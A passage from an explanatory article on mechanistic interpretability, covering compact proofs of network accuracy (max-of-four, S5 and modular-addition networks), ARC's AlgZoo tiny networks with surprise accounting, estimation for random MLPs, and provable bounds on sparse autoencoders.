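The true minimum of f + g is 10. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of only 0 + 0 = 0, because f is lowest at y = 2 and g at y = 1. But g depends mostly on y, so its average for each y (0.5 and 10.5) can be moved into f. Now f plus this average is 10.5 for both values of y, and what remains of g is never below −0.5, so the bound rises to 10, the true minimum. To know that this will help, a researcher has to know which variable a component mainly depends on, and the explanation provides this information. In the third and fourth rows of the next table, the trick doubles the guaranteed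 accuracy.

| Proof | Operations (to the nearest power of 2) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the averaging trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They also counted how many numbers each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. The count is about 2³⁰ for brute force (64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs) and about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof.

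If bounds measure the quality of an explanation, networks that fit the explanation better should get higher bounds. Gross and colleagues checked this for proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type, networks whose attention came closer to this description had higher bounds. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variance in the bounds.

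### Small errors that add up

The approximations in these proofs have small errors, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 1,000 terms each have an error of size ε with a random sign. The errors typically add up to about √1000·ε ≈ 32ε, because most of them cancel. Without a reason why they must cancel, the proof has to allow for a total error of 1,000ε.

Gross and colleagues simplified the attention scores, which are a product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished product leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation, but the bound on the combined error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. They had a similar problem with the direct path from the last number to the output, which contributes almost nothing to the real answers. One method of bounding the error from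 simplifying this path gave a guaranteed accuracy of 63.3%, while a cruder method gave 0.0003%. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. Let ε_l be the bound on the description's error at layer l. Then

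ε_l = K_l · ε_{l−1} + (the new error at layer l),

where K_l is the most that the layer can stretch any difference between two inputs. If K is 3 in every layer, an error in the first layer counts 59,049 times as much ten layers later, even if the real layers would have shrunk it. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

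Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same hidden unit, so the experimenters trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each unit. With these crosscoders, keeping only the dominant feature at each unit in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### What a failed bound revealed

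Proofs have been more informative about networks that multiply permutations. For 100 networks trained on S₅, Wu and colleagues built proofs from both the coset account and their own account, which is based on sets of vectors.

The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer, then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the margin is 5 and the differences can shift it by at most 4, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass this test. Because the idealised network treats all products symmetrically, its margin is the same for all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, so the program needs to run it on only one pair.

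| | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Vector-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found the two deviations already mentioned, missing pairs of vectors and a vector v that differs between units. Networks in which v varied also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck in a poorer solution. Without the networks that deviated in either way, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks have the properties that the earlier accounts describe, so checking for those properties could not have shown which networks deviated.

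The 0% for the coset account is harder to interpret. That account leaves many weights undetermined, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues add that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, since there is no set way to turn an informal explanation into a proof. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high bound is strong evidence for one.

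### An MLP that computes an area

The earlier analyses of modular addition described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but established the step in between by running the network on every input. By the standard of compact proofs, this does not explain the MLP at all. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step for networks with constant attention, which add modulo 59 by the pizza method. Such a network computes the midpoint of two numbers placed on a circle, and must then double the midpoint's angle.

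Each hidden unit has an input wave with some phase φ, and its output wave has a phase very close to 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units at one frequency therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs. Each unit acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, and its weights determine the width.

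This leads to a bound that can be computed in one pass over the units. If we set aside a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2. The flat top of a unit's rectangle is then wrong by at most 2x at a distance x from the unit's phase. Summing these maximum errors over the rectangles gives the bound, which doesn't depend on a, b or c and so covers all 3,481 input pairs at once.

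In the main network, the error bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Much of the gap comes from errors that cancel. The sum is too high where rectangles are crowded and too low where they are sparse, and Yip and colleagues found no way to account for this in the bound without heavy computation. They also trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in 82% of the cases they examined in those networks, the sum was within 10% of the integral. The bound covers only the MLP's approximation of the integral and doesn't guarantee any accuracy for the network as a whole.

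The analysis also explained why the outputs of these pizza networks look like those of a clock. The clock formula fits the main network's logits with an R² of 0.98, and the pizza formula with 0.86. Most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The pizza method fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the first factor reaches its highest value, −cos π = 1. The weaker wave supplies the signal that the pizza method lacks.

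### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about what typically happens might avoid the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded their project, takes this approach. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, intended as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely.

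For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its loss or accuracy by deduction from the weights. Running the network on random inputs also gives an estimate, but does so by generalising from examples. ARC judges a deduced estimate by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about the network, some deductive method can always do at least as well as sampling.

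The second criterion, surprise accounting, is stricter. A check that would succeed by chance once in 2ⁿ tries carries n bits of surprise. An explanation's total is the surprise of all the checks made on the weights, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. Training selects one network from among many, and that selection can also be measured in bits. ARC regards the network as fully understood if the explanation's total is no higher than the number of bits of selection. A higher total means that some facts counted as separate coincidences have a common cause.

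### A network with ten parameters

ARC's smallest worked example is a recurrent network, as are the two larger ones below. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden units and ten weights: two from the input, four between the hidden units and four to the output.

Rescaling the hidden units makes the input weights +1 and −1 without changing any answer. The first hidden unit then receives −p times its own previous value and q times the other's, and the second receives r times the first's and −s times its own. In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first, so Δ should be positive when x₁ is the smaller number. If x₀ is positive, the hidden units hold (x₀, 0) after the first step, and after the second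 they hold

max(0, x₁ − p·x₀) and max(0, r·x₀ − x₁).

The output weights subtract α times the first from β times the second, where α and β are positive. This gives three cases:

| Range of x₁ | Active units | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below p·x₀ | Second | β(r·x₀ − x₁), always positive |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ |
| Above r·x₀ | First | α(p·x₀ − x₁), always negative |

The answers in the first and last rows are always right. The middle row contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so the network is accurate there only if αp + βr is almost equal to α + β. In the trained network, the two sums are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ = 2,048. Negative values of x₀ give three more cases of the same kind, with q and s in place of r and p.

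The error rate follows from the geometry. The inputs are independent normal variables, so the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. A mismatch of 1/2,048 between the coefficients turns the network's boundary away from the true line by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. This creates two thin wedges of wrong answers, one on each side of the origin, and together they take up

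(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

of all directions. The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision, and the deduction needed only a handful of operations.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
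| Which coefficient is larger in the four outer cases | 4 |
| Near-equality in the two middle cases, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third row looks redundant. In the outer cases, the ratio of the coefficients is r, p, q or s, which the second row already compares with 1, so 36 bits should be enough. With or without that row, most of the surprise comes from the near-equalities, which probably took training to produce. ARC concludes that the total plausibly matches the bits that training put in, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

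### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every case works only because there are six. The number of cases grows exponentially with input length, so the list of checks would soon take more bits to write down than the weights.

The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden units and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every case, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less confident than it was about the first. The analysis was good enough to build a more accurate version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

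The third network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. Its accuracy is 95.3%, and ARC doesn't understand it. Some of its units have clear roles. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others and together track the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't:

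| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Units 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Unit 6, for instance, roughly equals the largest number so far, excluding the second-to-last, minus the latest number. By extending the pattern, ARC built a network that computes all ten maxima, each with one number left out, and is right 99% of the time. But this network needs 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's 16 have no counterpart in it. The trained network's other 11 units are mostly densely connected, and even the descriptions of the first five are approximations. ARC has not tracked the errors in these approximations, so they don't give an estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

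ARC has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that does as well as sampling. With 10,000 random inputs, sampling would typically be off by

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

Because one estimate could be close by luck, the method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. Other people have since described more of the hidden units, and one person gave a formula that closely fits the activity of four units at once. But these descriptions rely partly on patterns observed while running the network, and an estimate based on them would require deriving those patterns from the weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge.

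ARC's main progress since then has been on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that takes the weights of one particular random network and tracks summary statistics of the activations, such as averages and variances, from layer to layer instead of following individual inputs. For random MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions of the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of compute, in some cases using less than a hundredth as much as sampling. The advantage is even larger for rare outputs, which a sample usually misses.

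These estimates don't explain an algorithm, because a random network has none. They handle the patternless variation that ruins worst-case proofs, and a trained network presumably contains both structure and such variation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls trained networks essential for any practical use and says work on them is under way. A prize contest that ARC announced in 2026, with at least $100,000 for its later rounds, is also about random MLPs rather than the 432-parameter network.

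### Right about which inputs?

A proof of accuracy holds for a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues used the uniform distribution over all sequences of four numbers, though their method can handle others. Their networks copy numbers reliably only from about 7 upwards. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of smaller numbers, so a network could get them all wrong and still be more than 99.98% accurate. Similarly, a proof that a parity network is right about all strings of up to 20 symbols would not cover longer ones, where the trimmed counting program begins to fail.

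Even a perfect bound doesn't show that the network works like the process that generated its data. The brute-force proof gives the best possible bound but contains no information about the mechanism. A short proof contains some, because each shortcut depends on a fact about the weights, for example that attention to a number increases with its size, whatever the last number is. These facts describe how the network finds a maximum, and the proof would be the same whichever script had produced the labels. A short proof also doesn't rule out another of similar length that relies on a different description of the same weights.

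A detailed enough analysis can still show where a network departs from the rule. In ARC's ten-parameter example, the boundary for the rule "choose the smaller number" is the line x₀ = x₁, and the network's boundary is slightly off that line. The analysis locates every input on which the rule and the network disagree, which an accuracy of 99.99% alone does not.

### Is the standard too strict?

The bound of 0% for the coset account shows that a true but incomplete description can fail completely. If partial explanations get no credit, the method can't guide a researcher who is halfway to a full one. The savings in computing time have also been modest outside the simplest case. The proofs for S₅ ran three times as fast as brute force, not counting the months people may spend finding the explanation and writing the program.

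In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) nevertheless consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, because the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. They accept that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks, and describe this as an open problem. Jaburi also worked on the S₅ proofs. ARC responds to the charge of strictness by noting that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection. It argues that if researchers can't fully understand a few hundred parameters trained on such a task, they have little prospect of fully understanding a language model.

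Weaker claims about language models can be proved. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features that people can label. They proved limits on how much this approximation can differ from GPT-2's real activations, for every point in a region around a given sentence that includes versions with synonyms. The proofs cover one layer at a time and don't address the model's accuracy. The approximations were much less faithful in the later layers, and attacks that searched for bad cases confirmed that this wasn't just because the proven limits were too loose. Retraining one autoencoder to lower the proven limit cut it by about 90%. Yet of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three were certain to remain among the most active under every such rewording.

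ARC has also relaxed the standard, by no longer requiring that a person understand the result. It wants an algorithm that produces estimates for any network, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this. Such an algorithm could win the 432-parameter challenge without anyone learning what the other 11 hidden units do.
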